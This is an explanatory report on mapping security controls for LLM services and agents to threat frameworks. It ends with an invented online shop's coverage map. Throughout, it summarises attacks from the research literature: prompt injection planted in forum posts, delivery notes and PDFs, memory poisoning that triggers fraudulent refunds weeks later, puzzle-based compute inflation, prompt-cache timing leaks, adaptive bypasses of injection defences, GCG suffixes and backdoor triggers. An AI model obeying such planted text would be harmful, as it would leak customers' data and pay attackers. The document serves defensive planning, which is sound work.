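In *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Voicu (2026) compared direct and chained mappings for 20 controls from the AI Controls Matrix, a set of 243 control objectives from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. For the direct mapping, a language model classified each control by its function, such as preventing losses or supporting decisions. Eleven of the 20 could also be classified by following published crosswalks through the CIS Controls, a general list of security measures. The two methods agreed on 7 of the 11.

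The four conflicts show that the answer a company gets can depend on which route it takes through published tables, but they don't show which route was wrong. Voicu attributed them to ambiguity in how the same control is interpreted across crosswalks. The model's results closely matched a human expert's, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Eleven controls are too few for a reliable error rate.

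Two of Voicu's other tests found faults in the model itself. Rewording a control without changing its meaning altered the label about one time in five. The model also distinguished only three of eight pairs in which one control assessed a threat and the other resisted it. A company that had only measured its exposure to prompt injection could therefore get credit for preventing it.

The Art of Service, a compliance vendor, found worse problems in its own products. Its *What We Found Re-Judging 23,000 Control Mappings* describes an audit of 72 crosswalks that relied on one automated process. Reviewers asked whether the evidence a company produces for one control would satisfy an assessor checking the other, and they rejected 12,944 of 23,003 matches, or 56 percent. For example, the crosswalks matched a German cloud standard's criterion titled "Access to cloud customer data" with access restrictions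 in eight frameworks, but the criterion requires the provider to tell customers within 72 hours that someone has accessed their data.

The 56 percent figure comes from one process, which the vendor has since retired and replaced with one it now sells, so it isn't a general error rate for crosswalks. The test behind the figure is still a good one for any crosswalk, and it also explains why a match can depend on direction. The Art of Service puts the match between the EU's data protection law and SP 800-53 at 4.3 percent in one direction and 35 percent in the other, because the law's article on security overlaps heavily with the catalogue but its rules on consent and individual rights do not.

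Some publishers warn readers about the limits of these tables. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a page of user-submitted tables, states that listing a table does not imply that either framework comprehensively covers the other. OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* goes further by adding a "gap" note to standards it matches. One such note records that ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers a control. A note like this takes one line and shows how much of the control the standard covers, which a bare mark does not.

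### What 74.4 percent measures

Voicu points out that no authoritative crosswalk connects the AI Controls Matrix to NIST's frameworks. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* is an unofficial crosswalk. For each of the matrix's 243 controls, it gives an expert's rating of how well SP 800-53 addresses the requirement, a reason for the rating and a note of what is missing. The ratings average 74.4 percent, with 37 controls rated "full" (85 to 100 percent), 161 "substantial" (65 to 84), 43 "partial" (40 to 64) and 2 "weak" (1 to 39).

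The same ratings can produce very different coverage figures, depending on how good a match has to be before it counts.

| A control counts as covered if its rating is | Controls covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero | 243 | 100% |
| At least 65 percent | 198 | 81% |
| At least 85 percent | 37 | 15% |

A crosswalk that recorded only whether a match exists would report the figure in the first row. Publishing grades is clearly better, but a company has to interpret them carefully.

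The average can help a company that already follows SP 800-53 plan its work. It suggests that the company can extend its existing controls to cover most of the matrix, and the notes show where to extend them. For encryption, that means adding model weights and training data to what the company already protects.

The ratings compare two documents and don't test deployed controls against attacks, so the figure can't mean that such a company is safe from 74.4 percent of attacks on its AI systems. The ratings also depend on judgment, and a second expert could reasonably give 60 to a row that the first gave 80. The part left uncovered may also be the part that matters. Open Security Architecture matches the matrix's control on input validation to NIST's control on boundary protection, which includes firewalls, and notes that NIST lacks controls specific to AI interfaces. The malicious forum post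 would pass through a firewall as ordinary text. Boundary protection still appears as a match for at least six other controls in the table.

Averaging also hides weak spots. The matrix has 21 controls on encryption and keys but only one on the security boundaries of agents. An ordinary average counts each control equally, so if the ratings for four controls that matter greatly to an agent fell from 50 to zero, the average would drop by less than one percentage point.

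In some rows, the explanation does not fit the control's title, which is a more basic fault. The text under "AI Sandboxing", which should be about running AI in an isolated environment, discusses red-team testing. The row for data poisoning covers the governance of synthetic data, and a row whose title refers to telling prompts apart discusses fairness and explainability. Perhaps somebody wrote the text for a different version of the matrix, which would be the LLM07 problem again. The ratings in these rows may also belong to other controls, and a company with an agent would check several of these rows first.

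### ATLAS cases in OWASP categories

Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, compared ATLAS with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. They sorted 52 of the attacks that ATLAS records as case studies into the OWASP list, using categories fixed in advance. This is a fairer test than matching category titles, because a category has to account for something that an attacker or researcher did. They found substantial but uneven alignment, with three kinds of gap.

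Some OWASP categories are underrepresented in the ATLAS case studies, but the risks aren't necessarily rare. ATLAS collects attacks, so a category such as misinformation, which needs no attacker, will have few cases there however often it does harm. A company that used the case studies to decide which OWASP rows to fill in first would leave such risks until last.

Another gap concerns vulnerabilities specific to one modality, or kind of input or output, such as images or sound. The OWASP Top 10 covers language models, while ATLAS covers AI systems of every kind, including those that recognize faces or sort photographs. A company that runs both a chatbot and a face-recognition login can't rely on the OWASP list for the login, even if all ten rows are filled in.

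The remaining gap is attackers' preparation, which OWASP's categories do not capture but ATLAS covers in a separate tactic, AI Attack Staging. Much of this work happens on the attacker's own computers, where the company has no controls, so for many purposes the omission matters little. But an attacker who trains an imitation of the model may have to send the real one many queries, which a request limit or a log could catch. A map that uses only OWASP's rows lists the request limit as a control against unbounded consumption and gives nobody a reason to check the logs for signs of preparation.

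## Layered architectures and layers without a control

The company's request limit fills the row for unbounded consumption because it stops a script from sending thousands of questions. Someone could still run up the bill by planting text in the forum. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called OverThink, in which the planted text contains puzzles unrelated to the customer's question. A model that reasons before it answers works through the puzzles and gives the same answer it would have given without them, but uses far more computing. Slowdowns reached 18 times on one set of test questions and 46 times on another. The request limit doesn't prevent this because each request comes from an ordinary customer who stays well within it. A cap on how much text the model may generate per answer would limit the extra computing.

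A plain list of threats has one row for this, and the request limit has already filled it. The same can happen with any threat that has more than one way in. A layered map gives each threat a separate cell for every layer where it applies, so coverage counts cells instead of rows:

coverage by layer = threat-and-layer pairs with a control ÷ threat-and-layer pairs that apply

Here are the chatbot's three controls on a map that separates three of its layers.

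| Threat | Servers running the model | Interface | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | n/a | Input filter | None |
| Disclosure of a customer's data | None | Account login | None |
| Unbounded consumption | n/a | Request limit | None |

The company has a control for all three threats, but it covers only three of the seven pairs of threat and layer, or 43 percent. All three controls are at the interface. The context layer has no control, although all three threats apply there.

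### Five layers and five boundaries

Most companies rent a model from a provider instead of running one themselves. Zhou and colleagues divide such a service into five layers.

| Layer | What it contains | Who runs it for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Model supply | The trained model, its training data and any customized versions | Provider |
| Inference runtime | The servers that run the model for many companies at once | Provider |
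| Interface | The gateway that identifies callers, applies limits and bills for use | Provider, with the company's own login and filter in front |
| Context assembly | The software that joins instructions, questions, forum posts and tool results | Company |
| Output | Replies to customers and actions taken through tools | Company |

The last column shows which gaps the company can close itself. It can add a control to the context, but it has to persuade the provider to change the runtime. Of the 50 published defences that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, customers can deploy 20 without the provider's help. The provider has to install the other 30, which include every cryptographic and hardware protection.

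The model also has five trust boundaries, where parties with no reason to trust each other meet. Researchers have found weaknesses at all five:

- **Outside callers and the interface.** Carlini and colleagues extracted part of the weights of OpenAI's production models through the interface for less than $20. Providers later restricted the features that made this possible.
- **Companies that share a provider's servers.** Providers often store parts of recent prompts so that they can process similar ones faster. An attacker who shares the store can guess at another company's prompt and learn from the response time whether the guess was right. In late 2024, Gu and colleagues found stores shared between users at 7 of 17 providers.
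- **Different sources of text inside the context.** The company's instructions, the customer's question and outside material such as the forum post meet here. In a 2024 test by Zhan and colleagues, planted instructions succeeded 24 percent of the time against an agent built on GPT-4.
- **The company and its provider.** In mid-2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 access points to Meta's Llama models at nine providers. At 11 of them, the outputs differed from those of the model that Meta had released.
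- **The provider and its suppliers.** Zhao and colleagues scanned Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious scripts for loading datasets.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate how four attacks could affect one company's chatbot. The company's input filter would detect none of them. A forum post would enter the chatbot's context, and the agent would then send the assembled text to the attacker. Another company on the same servers would work out the chatbot's instructions from response times. A reseller between the company and the provider would substitute a cheaper model and overstate the usage.

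### The boundary inside the context

Software can check what crosses most of these boundaries. For example, the gateway can refuse a caller without a valid key. Current models have no such check inside the context, because instructions and forum posts arrive as a single sequence of text.

Some developers have trained models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above retrieved text. Others mark untrusted text with special delimiters or add a second model to look for injections. These measures make injection harder, but they all rely on a model's judgement of text that an attacker wrote. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve defences against injection and similar attacks. They bypassed all twelve, with success rates above 90 percent against most, whereas the original evaluations had mostly reported rates near zero.

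A company can instead enforce the boundary outside the model. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other processes untrusted text but can't choose tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. If a customer asks how to reset a device, the program might search the forum, summarize the results and reply. A malicious post could put false advice in the summary, but it couldn't add an account lookup, because the program has no such step.

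This design is less flexible because it can't carry out requests in which untrusted text has to determine the next action, such as "follow the steps in the top forum answer".

Special delimiters and a CaMeL-style design would both count as a "Yes" in the context column, but only the CaMeL-style design limits the damage after an injection succeeds against the model that reads the post. A useful map would therefore record which of them the company has.

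### What 120 studies cover

Zhou and colleagues also sorted 120 studies from 2020 to 2026 by the security goals they address. A study can count towards more than one goal. The defence counts below come from their published coding of each study.

| Goal | What it requires | Studies | Of which defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and application confidentiality | Weights and the developer's instructions stay secret | 25 | 11 |
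| User and data confidentiality | Prompts, replies and training data stay private | 46 | 22 |
| Behavioural integrity | The model follows its rules and the right person's instructions | 53 | 20 |
| Service integrity | The company gets the model and the bill it agreed to | 7 | 4 |
| Availability and cost | The service stays responsive and affordable under attack | 5 | 0 |
| Accountability and provenance | Others can trace outputs and audit behaviour | 5 | 4 |

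Behavioural integrity, which includes prompt injection, appears in 44.2 percent of the studies. The last three goals together appear in 16 studies, or 13.3 percent.

The real imbalance is probably larger, because Zhou and colleagues took only a representative sample of work on behavioural integrity, which has a much bigger literature, but tried to find everything on the other goals. They also ran extra searches for service integrity and for availability and cost. Recent work is underrepresented, since new papers have few citations and databases hadn't indexed all of them. The percentages describe where researchers have worked, so a company can't use them to estimate how likely each kind of failure is.

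None of the 50 defences addresses availability and cost, and none addresses an attacker in the supply chain. Companies may still have controls they can install. The review excludes general cloud security, so an ordinary spending cap would not appear in it, and Zhou and colleagues themselves describe rate limits as a normal part of the interface. They also gave each study a single type, so Zhao and colleagues' scan of Hugging Face counts only as a measurement, although a company could use the same method to check a model before installing it. The zeros do suggest that few researchers have tested whether ordinary controls cope with attacks peculiar to AI, such as the puzzles in the forum post.

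A company can also lack protection even when a published defence exists. SafeKV, a defence for shared prompt stores, keeps text that it classifies as sensitive out of the shared part. In its developers' tests, it stopped more than 94 percent of timing attacks. But only the provider can install it, and the tests used open-source serving software, so the company would still have to ask its provider how it separates customers. Gu and colleagues' audit is better evidence of what providers deploy because they tested live services, though providers may have changed their practices since 2024.

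Service integrity has a gap of its own in the frameworks that companies use for their rows. Zhou and colleagues define it by two conditions:

difference between the model served and the model agreed ≤ ε

amount billed = published price of the tokens used

Providers bill by the token, a short piece of text, and ε is a small allowance for harmless differences between machines. A provider that quietly substitutes a cheaper model breaks the first condition, and one that overstates the token count breaks the second. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations, including ATLAS and the 2025 OWASP list. None requires that customers be able to verify which model handled a request or how many tokens it used. A company that took its rows only from these sources could fill every row without considering whether it can verify either.

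Gao and colleagues' statistical test is the only defence in the review for this goal that a customer can run alone. It compares the service's answers with those of a reference copy of the model. A customer using a closed model has no such copy, so it can only check whether the service has changed since its last test. The test can't check the bill.

### Seven layers and four delays

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides the agent itself more finely. The seven layers are the foundation model, the agent's reasoning, its memory, its tools, its coordination with other agents, the ecosystem of outside components, and governance, which includes logs and accountability. Chu then adds a time dimension, the delay between planting an attack and the harm:

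- The harm follows within the same call to the model.
- It follows later in the same session.
- It follows in a later session, through something the agent stored in memory.
- It has no link to sessions, either because a hidden trigger in the model's weights can fire at any time or because the agent's behaviour drifts gradually.

Chu illustrates the third delay with a customer-service agent that remembers past cases. A user sends a PDF receipt containing tiny text that tells the agent to approve, without checks, any future refund above $500 for a certain customer. The agent stores this in its memory and replies normally. Six weeks later, it retrieves the entry and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. Each session looks routine, so a monitor that examines one session at a time would miss the connection. If the company gave its own chatbot a memory, even a map with a separate memory layer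 could hide this gap by marking monitoring with a single "Yes".

Chu reviewed 116 papers from 2021 to April 2026 and placed each in one or more of 28 combinations of layer and delay, making 144 placements. The top three layers (coordination, ecosystem and governance) are thinly studied at the two longest delays. These six combinations have 9 placements, or 6.3 percent, whereas an even spread would give them about 31.

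The coding rules account for some of this. A paper counts under the third delay only if it involves writing to memory, which points towards the memory layer. Hidden triggers are stored in the model's weights, which points towards the foundation layer. In doubtful cases Chu chose the lower layer and the shorter delay. All three rules steer papers away from the region where Chu found few. Chu was the only coder, and tested the result by dropping papers or moving them at random. The share stayed below 9 percent, but Chu acknowledges that random changes can't correct for rules that bias the result in one direction.

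Chu also claims that the most severe threats are in this region, but doesn't measure severity. One of Chu's examples, corrupted long-term memory, is in the memory layer, which is outside the region. It's safer to conclude that researchers have published little about slow attacks on groups of agents and their suppliers. None of the ten security benchmarks in the survey tests an attack that crosses from one session to another, so a company would have trouble finding evidence that its defences work against such attacks.

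Seven of the 28 cells have no published defence. Chu says three of those seven contain documented attacks, but this looks like an undercount because a fourth, for hidden triggers in the foundation model, has six placements, including papers that demonstrate such triggers. As with Zhou and colleagues, the cells without a defence show gaps in published research. Chu left out most vendor advisories and practitioners' conference talks, where a working control might appear first.

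### Whether every layer needs its own control

Chu offers a short proof that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another:

P(alert | attack) = P(alert | no attack)

The proof clearly applies to the company's input filter, because a malicious forum post leaves the customer's question unchanged. The proof assumes that the control reads only its own layer and that the attack changes nothing there.

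Chu concludes from this that an agent needs defences at every layer, but the proof does not fully support that conclusion. Once the forum post makes the chatbot call its account tool, the attack is no longer confined to the context. The account rule, which limits that tool to the logged-in customer's own record, would block the call wherever the injection came from. One control can therefore protect against attacks that enter at several layers, if each attack must pass through it to cause harm.

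The same rule would not stop the puzzles, which cost money without any tool call, or a post that makes the chatbot give customers a fake support number. The company can use an empty layer to decide where to trace these paths, but an attack there may still fail because a control further along stops it.

### Five attacks and their OWASP labels

A company that uses OWASP's categories could also choose the wrong control for the layer under attack. To show this, Chu took five documented attacks, gave each the closest label from OWASP's 2023 list, and compared the defence the label suggested with the one the layer suggested.

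| Attack | OWASP label (2023) | Layer | Defence Chu derives from the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tampered server for the email tool Postmark secretly copied outgoing mail to an attacker | Insecure plugin design | Ecosystem | Verify the server's description before loading it |
| Text in project files made the coding assistant GitHub Copilot run commands | Insecure plugin design | Tools | Isolate tool outputs and mark them as untrusted |
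| Planted documents corrupted the answers of a system that uses retrieval | Training data poisoning | Memory | Record where each stored entry came from |
| One hijacked agent passed the attack on to others | Prompt injection | Coordination | Authenticate messages and use different models |
| A computed string of characters, known as a GCG suffix, overrode a model's refusals | Prompt injection | Foundation model | Train the model against such strings |

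Chu counts three attacks under prompt injection in the caption, but the entries show only two, so the evidence consists of two pairs. The prompt injection pair alone is enough to prove that attacks with the same label can need different defences, because authenticating messages between agents does not protect against a string that a user types.

Whether the labels separate the other pair depends on the edition of the OWASP list. OWASP dropped insecure plugin design as a category in 2025, so a company using the 2026 list would probably file the tampered email server under supply chain and the Copilot attack under prompt injection.

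Chu also chose the defences that the labels supposedly recommend, and one of those choices is doubtful. Chu matches the GCG suffix's label to a filter that rejects improbable text, then dismisses the filter because GCG suffixes look probable enough to pass. But Zhou and colleagues report that these filters detect computed strings and miss attacks in fluent prose. OWASP's advice on prompt injection also goes beyond filtering, since it tells companies to limit what the model may do.

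The five cases support the modest rule of finding out where an attack enters before choosing a control. They don't support Chu's claim that labels cause companies to misallocate controls, because Chu studied no companies. Testing that claim would require the maps companies made from OWASP's labels and a record of the attacks that later got through.

### MAESTRO and the AI Defense Matrix

Two practitioners' frameworks divide AI systems differently. Ken Huang's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025) introduced MAESTRO through the Cloud Security Alliance. Its seven layers are parts of the technology an organization builds and runs: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. The security and compliance layer spans the other six.

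Each layer has its own list of threats, so the same threat can appear several times. Denial of service, which means making a system unavailable, appears under data operations, agent frameworks, infrastructure and evaluation. A flat list with one row for denial of service could look complete when only the infrastructure is protected. MAESTRO also treats monitoring as a target. Attackers can feed false data to monitoring tools to hide an intrusion, and a badly configured dashboard can expose private data. For the chatbot, the exposed data might be a log of customers' account details, which the login check does not protect.

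The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, expands the seven layers to ten, with governance, safety, monitoring and identity management cutting across the rest. It follows the reference architecture in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), which groups the ten layers into three domains. The first covers infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge; the second covers agency, environment and execution; and the third covers governance and accountability. Companies should refer to layers by name because layer 7 is the agent ecosystem in the first MAESTRO and governance in Chu's model.

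Zeltser and Yu's *The AI Defense Matrix* uses assets, the things a company has to protect, instead of layers. It maps eight classes of asset against the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The assets include the model, its training data, AI-generated code and the identities of agents.

Sorting the chatbot's three controls by function shows that they all belong under "protect", which the other models may not show. If the forum post gets through, the company has no listed control for noticing it, finding out whose data leaked or repairing the damage. A second input filter would strengthen "protect" but leave the cells for those other functions empty.

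However, the matrix is less helpful in finding the forum post. AI Defense Matrix's *Framework Alignment* places prompt injection in two rows, orchestration tools and runtime AI data, and runtime AI data includes users' prompts and retrieved content. The company's filter would therefore fill the runtime data row and hide the gap, as it does on the OWASP list. Zeltser wrote that the matrix's creators were "not certain" they had grouped the assets into rows correctly, and invited security leaders to point out gaps.

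| Model | What it divides the system into | Where the forum post would probably go | What it makes easier to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Stages of a rented service | Context assembly | Who has to install the control |
| Chu | Parts of an agent, with a delay | Memory or tools | Attacks that take effect in a later session |
| MAESTRO (2025) | Parts of the technology stack | Data operations | Attacks on monitoring and evaluation |
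| AI Defense Matrix | Assets and security functions | Runtime AI data | Missing detection, response and recovery |

For the help-page chatbot, Zhou and colleagues' division is the most useful starting point because the company rents its model and its largest gap is in the context. Their review excludes false statements made without an attacker, so the company itself would have to list the invented refund policy as a threat at the output layer. A company with several agents that share a memory would get more from Chu's layers.

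### Gaps in the market

The AI Defense Matrix has a public product catalogue, so an empty cell can also mean that no listed product covers it. Zeltser counted 239 products in the catalogue. Almost half protect runtime AI data, while more than a quarter of the 48 cells have no product. Only nine products can help respond to an attack on AI assets, and two can help recover from one. Zeltser and Yu searched specifically for such products and mostly found announcements, promised features and general recovery tools with an AI label.

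The catalogue records which cells a product covers, not how many attacks it stops, so the products in a crowded cell may not work. Zeltser explains the pattern by noting that responding and recovering depend more on people than on technology. The catalogue also leaves out general-purpose tools, so companies may have defences even where a cell is empty. The company could fill its own "recover" cell without buying anything. It would need a clean copy of the chatbot's settings and search index, a written procedure for removing a malicious post, and a member of staff who has practised using both.

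## A worked map for one customer-service agent

The help-page chatbot could look up accounts and open tickets, but it couldn't pay anyone. An agent that can also make payments and keep customer information between conversations needs a fuller map. The example here is an online shop that sells kitchen appliances. The shop, its agent and all their figures are invented. The agent runs on a provider's model. It answers questions from help documents, looks up orders, pays refunds and keeps notes on each customer for later conversations.

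### Components and owners

OWASP's *AI Security Overview* suggests that a company begin by drawing how data, instructions and actions move through its system. The company then lists the parts at each step and assigns each part an owner or supplier. Each part needs its own label because many products mix supplier-hosted models with models the company runs itself. At the shop, the provider hosts the main model, and the input filter is a small model on the shop's own servers.

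| Component | Layer | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Model supply | Provider |
| Servers that run the model | Serving | Provider |
| Chat window on the website | Interface | Web team, using an outside vendor's script |
| Login, request limit and input filter | Interface | Security team |
| Instructions and help documents | Context | Customer-service team |
| Memory of past conversations | Context | Software team |
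| Order lookup and replies | Output | Software team |
| Refund tool | Output | Payments team |

The chat window is easy to overlook because it seems like a matter of web design. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a retail website that loads its chatbot through another company's script. An attacker who compromises the script can do more damage than in an ordinary attack of this kind, because the chatbot can access the logged-in customer's session and conversation history. The shop's web team had installed such a window without telling the security team. OWASP AI Exchange recommends that organizations make sure they know about all their AI projects, and notes that they can extend their existing service inventories to do so.

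### Data and permissions

The shop next traces who can write text that the model will read. Its staff write most of the help documents, but manufacturers supply the product manuals. Every order has a delivery note, which the customer types at checkout and the agent reads whenever it looks up the order. The memory holds the agent's summaries, which repeat what customers told it. Outsiders can therefore get text to the model through the manuals, delivery notes and memory, as well as the chat window.

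All customers' notes are in one search index, and the search doesn't check whose notes it returns. OWASP warns that such indexes rarely enforce the access rules of the systems the documents came from.

The agent can open orders, save notes and pay refunds of up to $50. Staff must approve larger refunds. The payment software enforces this limit, so nothing written to the model can change it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends enforcing limits this way.

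But the limit applies to each refund separately. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out that an agent can chain individually permitted tool calls into an outcome that nobody authorized. The shop's agent could pay out $450 in ten refunds of $45 without staff seeing any of them.

OWASP also tells companies to look for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the attacker's text reaches the model, the model can reach sensitive data, and it can send data out. The shop's agent meets the first two through delivery notes and order records. A reply could meet the third if it contained an image whose web address included a customer's details, because the browser would send those details to the attacker's server when it loaded the image. The shop blocks this route by removing links and code from replies.

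### The threats that apply

OWASP shortens the list of possible threats with questions such as who trains the model, who runs it, whether the system adds other data to its input and whether it can trigger actions. The shop doesn't train a model, so it removes theft of its own training data from the list.

The shop can't exclude the threat of instructions hidden in documents. In one of OWASP's examples, that threat is only theoretical because the company is worried only about leaks and its agent has no way to send data to an attacker. The shop's agent pays refunds, so hidden instructions can do harm even if no data leaves. The shop should record why it excludes each threat, because a new tool or data source could make the threat relevant again.

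The questions about the model's behaviour concern manipulation by attackers, so the shop adds invented policies itself. It ends up with ten threats.

### The map

Ten threats and five layers make 50 cells. A cell applies if the threat can start at that layer or cause direct harm there, and 22 of the 50 apply. For each control, the shop records the best evidence it has: a document for a listed control, a live setting for a deployed one, or a dated result for a tested one. OWASP advises recording the model version and configuration with each test, since a small change can invalidate the result.

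In the map, a dash marks a cell that doesn't apply. "Empty" marks one that applies but has no control on record.

| Threat | Model supply | Serving | Interface | Context | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer types instructions that override the shop's | – | – | Input filter: tested | – | Empty |
| A document or delivery note carries hidden instructions | – | – | – | Empty | Customer confirms each action: listed |
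| The agent reveals another customer's data | – | Provider's promise to separate customers: listed | Login: tested | Empty | Empty |
| The agent pays a refund that isn't due | – | – | Empty | – | Staff approval above $50: tested |
| A false note in memory misleads a later conversation | – | – | – | Empty | Empty |
| The agent invents a policy | Empty | – | – | Empty | Empty |
| Requests run up the computing bill | – | – | Request limit: deployed | Empty | – |
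| Somebody tampers with the model or the chat window | Provider's security certificate: listed | – | Empty | – | – |
| The agent's own instructions leak | – | Empty | – | – | Reply filter: deployed |
| A reply contains harmful code or links | – | – | – | – | Code and link removal: deployed |

A tested control also counts as deployed, and a deployed one as listed, which gives these totals.

| Layer | Cells that apply | Listed | Deployed | Tested |
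|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model supply | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Serving | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Interface | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Context | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **22** | **9** | **6** | **3** |

The shop can now report four different coverage figures for the same agent on the same day.

| What the shop counts | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Threats with a listed control at any layer | 8 ÷ 10 | 80% |
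| Cells with a listed control | 9 ÷ 22 | 41% |
| Cells with a deployed control | 6 ÷ 22 | 27% |
| Cells with a tested control | 3 ÷ 22 | 14% |

A manager who sees only the 80 percent figure would look for the two threats without a control, false notes and invented policies. Hidden instructions would seem to be covered, although the only measure against them is a confirmation step that nobody has switched on. The manager also wouldn't learn that the context layer has no controls.

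The approval limit counts as tested because testers asked the agent for a $500 refund and the payment software held it for approval. Nobody tested whether a series of smaller refunds, such as ten of $45, would go through without approval.

The shop enters each control only in the cell it was designed for. Under a more generous rule, the approval limit would also fill the output cells for typed instructions and false notes, since both can lead to a refund. Listed coverage would then be 11 of 22 cells, or 50 percent, and 9 of 10 threats. Either rule is defensible if the shop states it and uses the same one in every report.

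### Why 13 cells are empty

An empty cell doesn't show why it is empty, and the reason determines what the shop should do next.

| Reason | Cells | Threat and layer |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier owns it | 2 | Invented policies (model supply); leaked instructions (serving) |
| The shop accepted the risk | 2 | Typed instructions (output); invented policies (output) |
| Evidence is missing | 3 | Another customer's data (output); refunds that aren't due (interface); invented policies (context) |
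| Nobody noticed | 6 | Hidden instructions, another customer's data, false notes and the computing bill (all context); false notes (output); tampering with the chat window (interface) |

Where the supplier owns the cell, the shop can't install a control itself, but it still answers to its customers. For example, an update from the provider might make the model invent policies more often, or another of the provider's customers might work out the agent's instructions from response times. When a company can't implement a control, OWASP advises making it a requirement for the supplier and then checking the supplier's evidence. If the supplier won't explain how it handles a risk, the company can accept the risk, add its own protection or switch suppliers.

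The shop can protect itself in both cases with fairly little effort. It can keep secrets out of the instructions, so that a leak does little harm. It can also request notice of model updates and ask the agent a fixed set of policy questions after each one.

OWASP suggests asking a provider where the model runs, how long it keeps customers' data, what it logs and whether it trains on the input. The answers need careful reading, because "private instance" may describe only the interface and not the model behind it. A company can also send the provider less data. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 20 defences against a provider that misuses its position, and a company can deploy only six of them on its own. Five of those six change or withhold sensitive text before it leaves the company. The shop's agent rarely needs a full name or address to answer a question about an order, so the shop could replace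 them with placeholders.

Responsibility for a cell also depends on how the model is deployed. Zhou and colleagues describe private deployments, common in finance, healthcare and government, in which the model runs in an environment that the customer controls or audits. If the shop moved to an environment it controlled, it would become responsible for the serving cells.

When the shop accepts a risk, it should record who accepted it, on what date, and what would reopen the decision, such as a higher refund limit. It has accepted two risks. If a customer goads the agent into writing something offensive, usually only that customer sees it, and the shop has decided that this doesn't matter. The shop will also honour policies the agent invents if they cost up to $50. It expects about 40 of these cases a year, costing at most $2,000 in total, while having staff check every reply would cost $20,000.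 Accepted cells should stay in the count, because removing these two would raise listed coverage from 41 to 45 percent without any new control.

The shop may already have some of the controls for which it lacks evidence. Its developers believe the order system opens only the logged-in customer's orders. The payments team believes its fraud checks cover refunds from the chat, and the customer-service team says it reviews the help documents every quarter. None of them can produce a setting, a log or a schedule to prove it. The shop should give each team a deadline to find proof and leave the control's cell empty until it does. If all three controls turn out to be running, listed coverage rises to 55 percent and deployed coverage to 41 percent without any new purchases.

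The six cells that nobody noticed need an owner before they need a product. Four are in the context layer, where one team writes the documents and another runs the memory, and neither thought of its work as security. Some of the repairs are simple:

- The software team can separate the notes by customer, so that a search can't return someone else's.
- It can also cap the length of the text that the model generates for each answer.
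- The payments team can check refunds against the order record and ignore the agent's notes.
- The web team can fix the chat window's script at a version it has inspected.

Hidden instructions and false notes are harder to stop at the context layer, because the agent has to read documents and notes to do its job. The shop can at least withhold delivery notes, which the model doesn't need.

### How companies find such gaps

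An inventory would have listed the chat window but not the route from a false note to a refund. Finding that route takes someone who knows how the agent's memory works and someone who knows how refunds work. OWASP recommends threat-modelling sessions that include people from all the engineering teams. It also offers an AI tool that generates questions about a company's system, but even when the questions are right, the results are limited by what the person answering knows.

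Published tables can help a session get started. One from RAND, a US research organization, lists security controls with the threats each one mitigates. Limiting the model's interface to authorized users, for example, is listed against five threats, including excessive agency and model theft. To find gaps, a company has to read the table in reverse, looking for threats that none of its controls mitigate. It also has to convert the OWASP numbers, because RAND uses the 2023 list.

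Red teams try out attacks, so they find gaps that sessions miss. A tester told to get as much money as possible out of the shop's agent would probably think of splitting a refund. One success proves that a gap exists, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that there is none, since another tester might have found a way through.

### Scoring evidence by rule

The results of sessions and red teams depend on who takes part. The program by Huang and colleagues, which rates how feasible each ATLAS technique is, uses fixed rules meant to reduce that dependence. Each of the 62 controls on its full list is tied to particular evidence. An assessor who can't find that evidence enters 0, so the shop's three unproven controls would all score 0.

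The program then combines the scores into a strength for each ATLAS mitigation. Some controls are mandatory, while others are alternatives to one another:

strength of mitigation = the lower of (weakest mandatory control, strongest alternative)

If the mandatory controls score 3 and 1 and the alternatives score 0 and 2, the mitigation's strength is 1. Its effect on a technique's feasibility rating depends on whether it is "core", meaning that it directly blocks the attack. If any core mitigation has strength 0, the technique is rated 3, the highest feasibility, regardless of what else the company has done. The lowest rating, 0, requires every core mitigation to have strength 3 and every optional one to have at least 2. In the example, a core mitigation of strength 1 gives a rating of 2, provided no other core mitigation has strength 0.

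Huang and colleagues tested how much the choice of mandatory controls matters. Their three versions affect the example as follows if this is the technique's only core mitigation and its optional mitigations are strong.

| Rule | Strength of the mitigation | Feasibility of the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Original: some mandatory controls, some alternatives | 1 | 2 |
| Strict: every control is mandatory | 0 | 3 |
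| Permissive: any one control is enough | 3 | 0 |

The same four scores can therefore produce the best or the worst rating, depending on the rule. On five open-source projects, the strict rule gave every technique the highest feasibility both before and after the researchers raised the scores of a chosen set of controls, which makes it useless for choosing what to fix. The other two rules reflected the improvement.

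Only 15 of the 62 controls leave evidence in public code, and in the evaluation the program assessed only the 54 techniques that had at least one mitigation linked to those 15. It left out techniques without such a link, including any for which MITRE lists no mitigation. A company using the program would have to list the omitted techniques separately.
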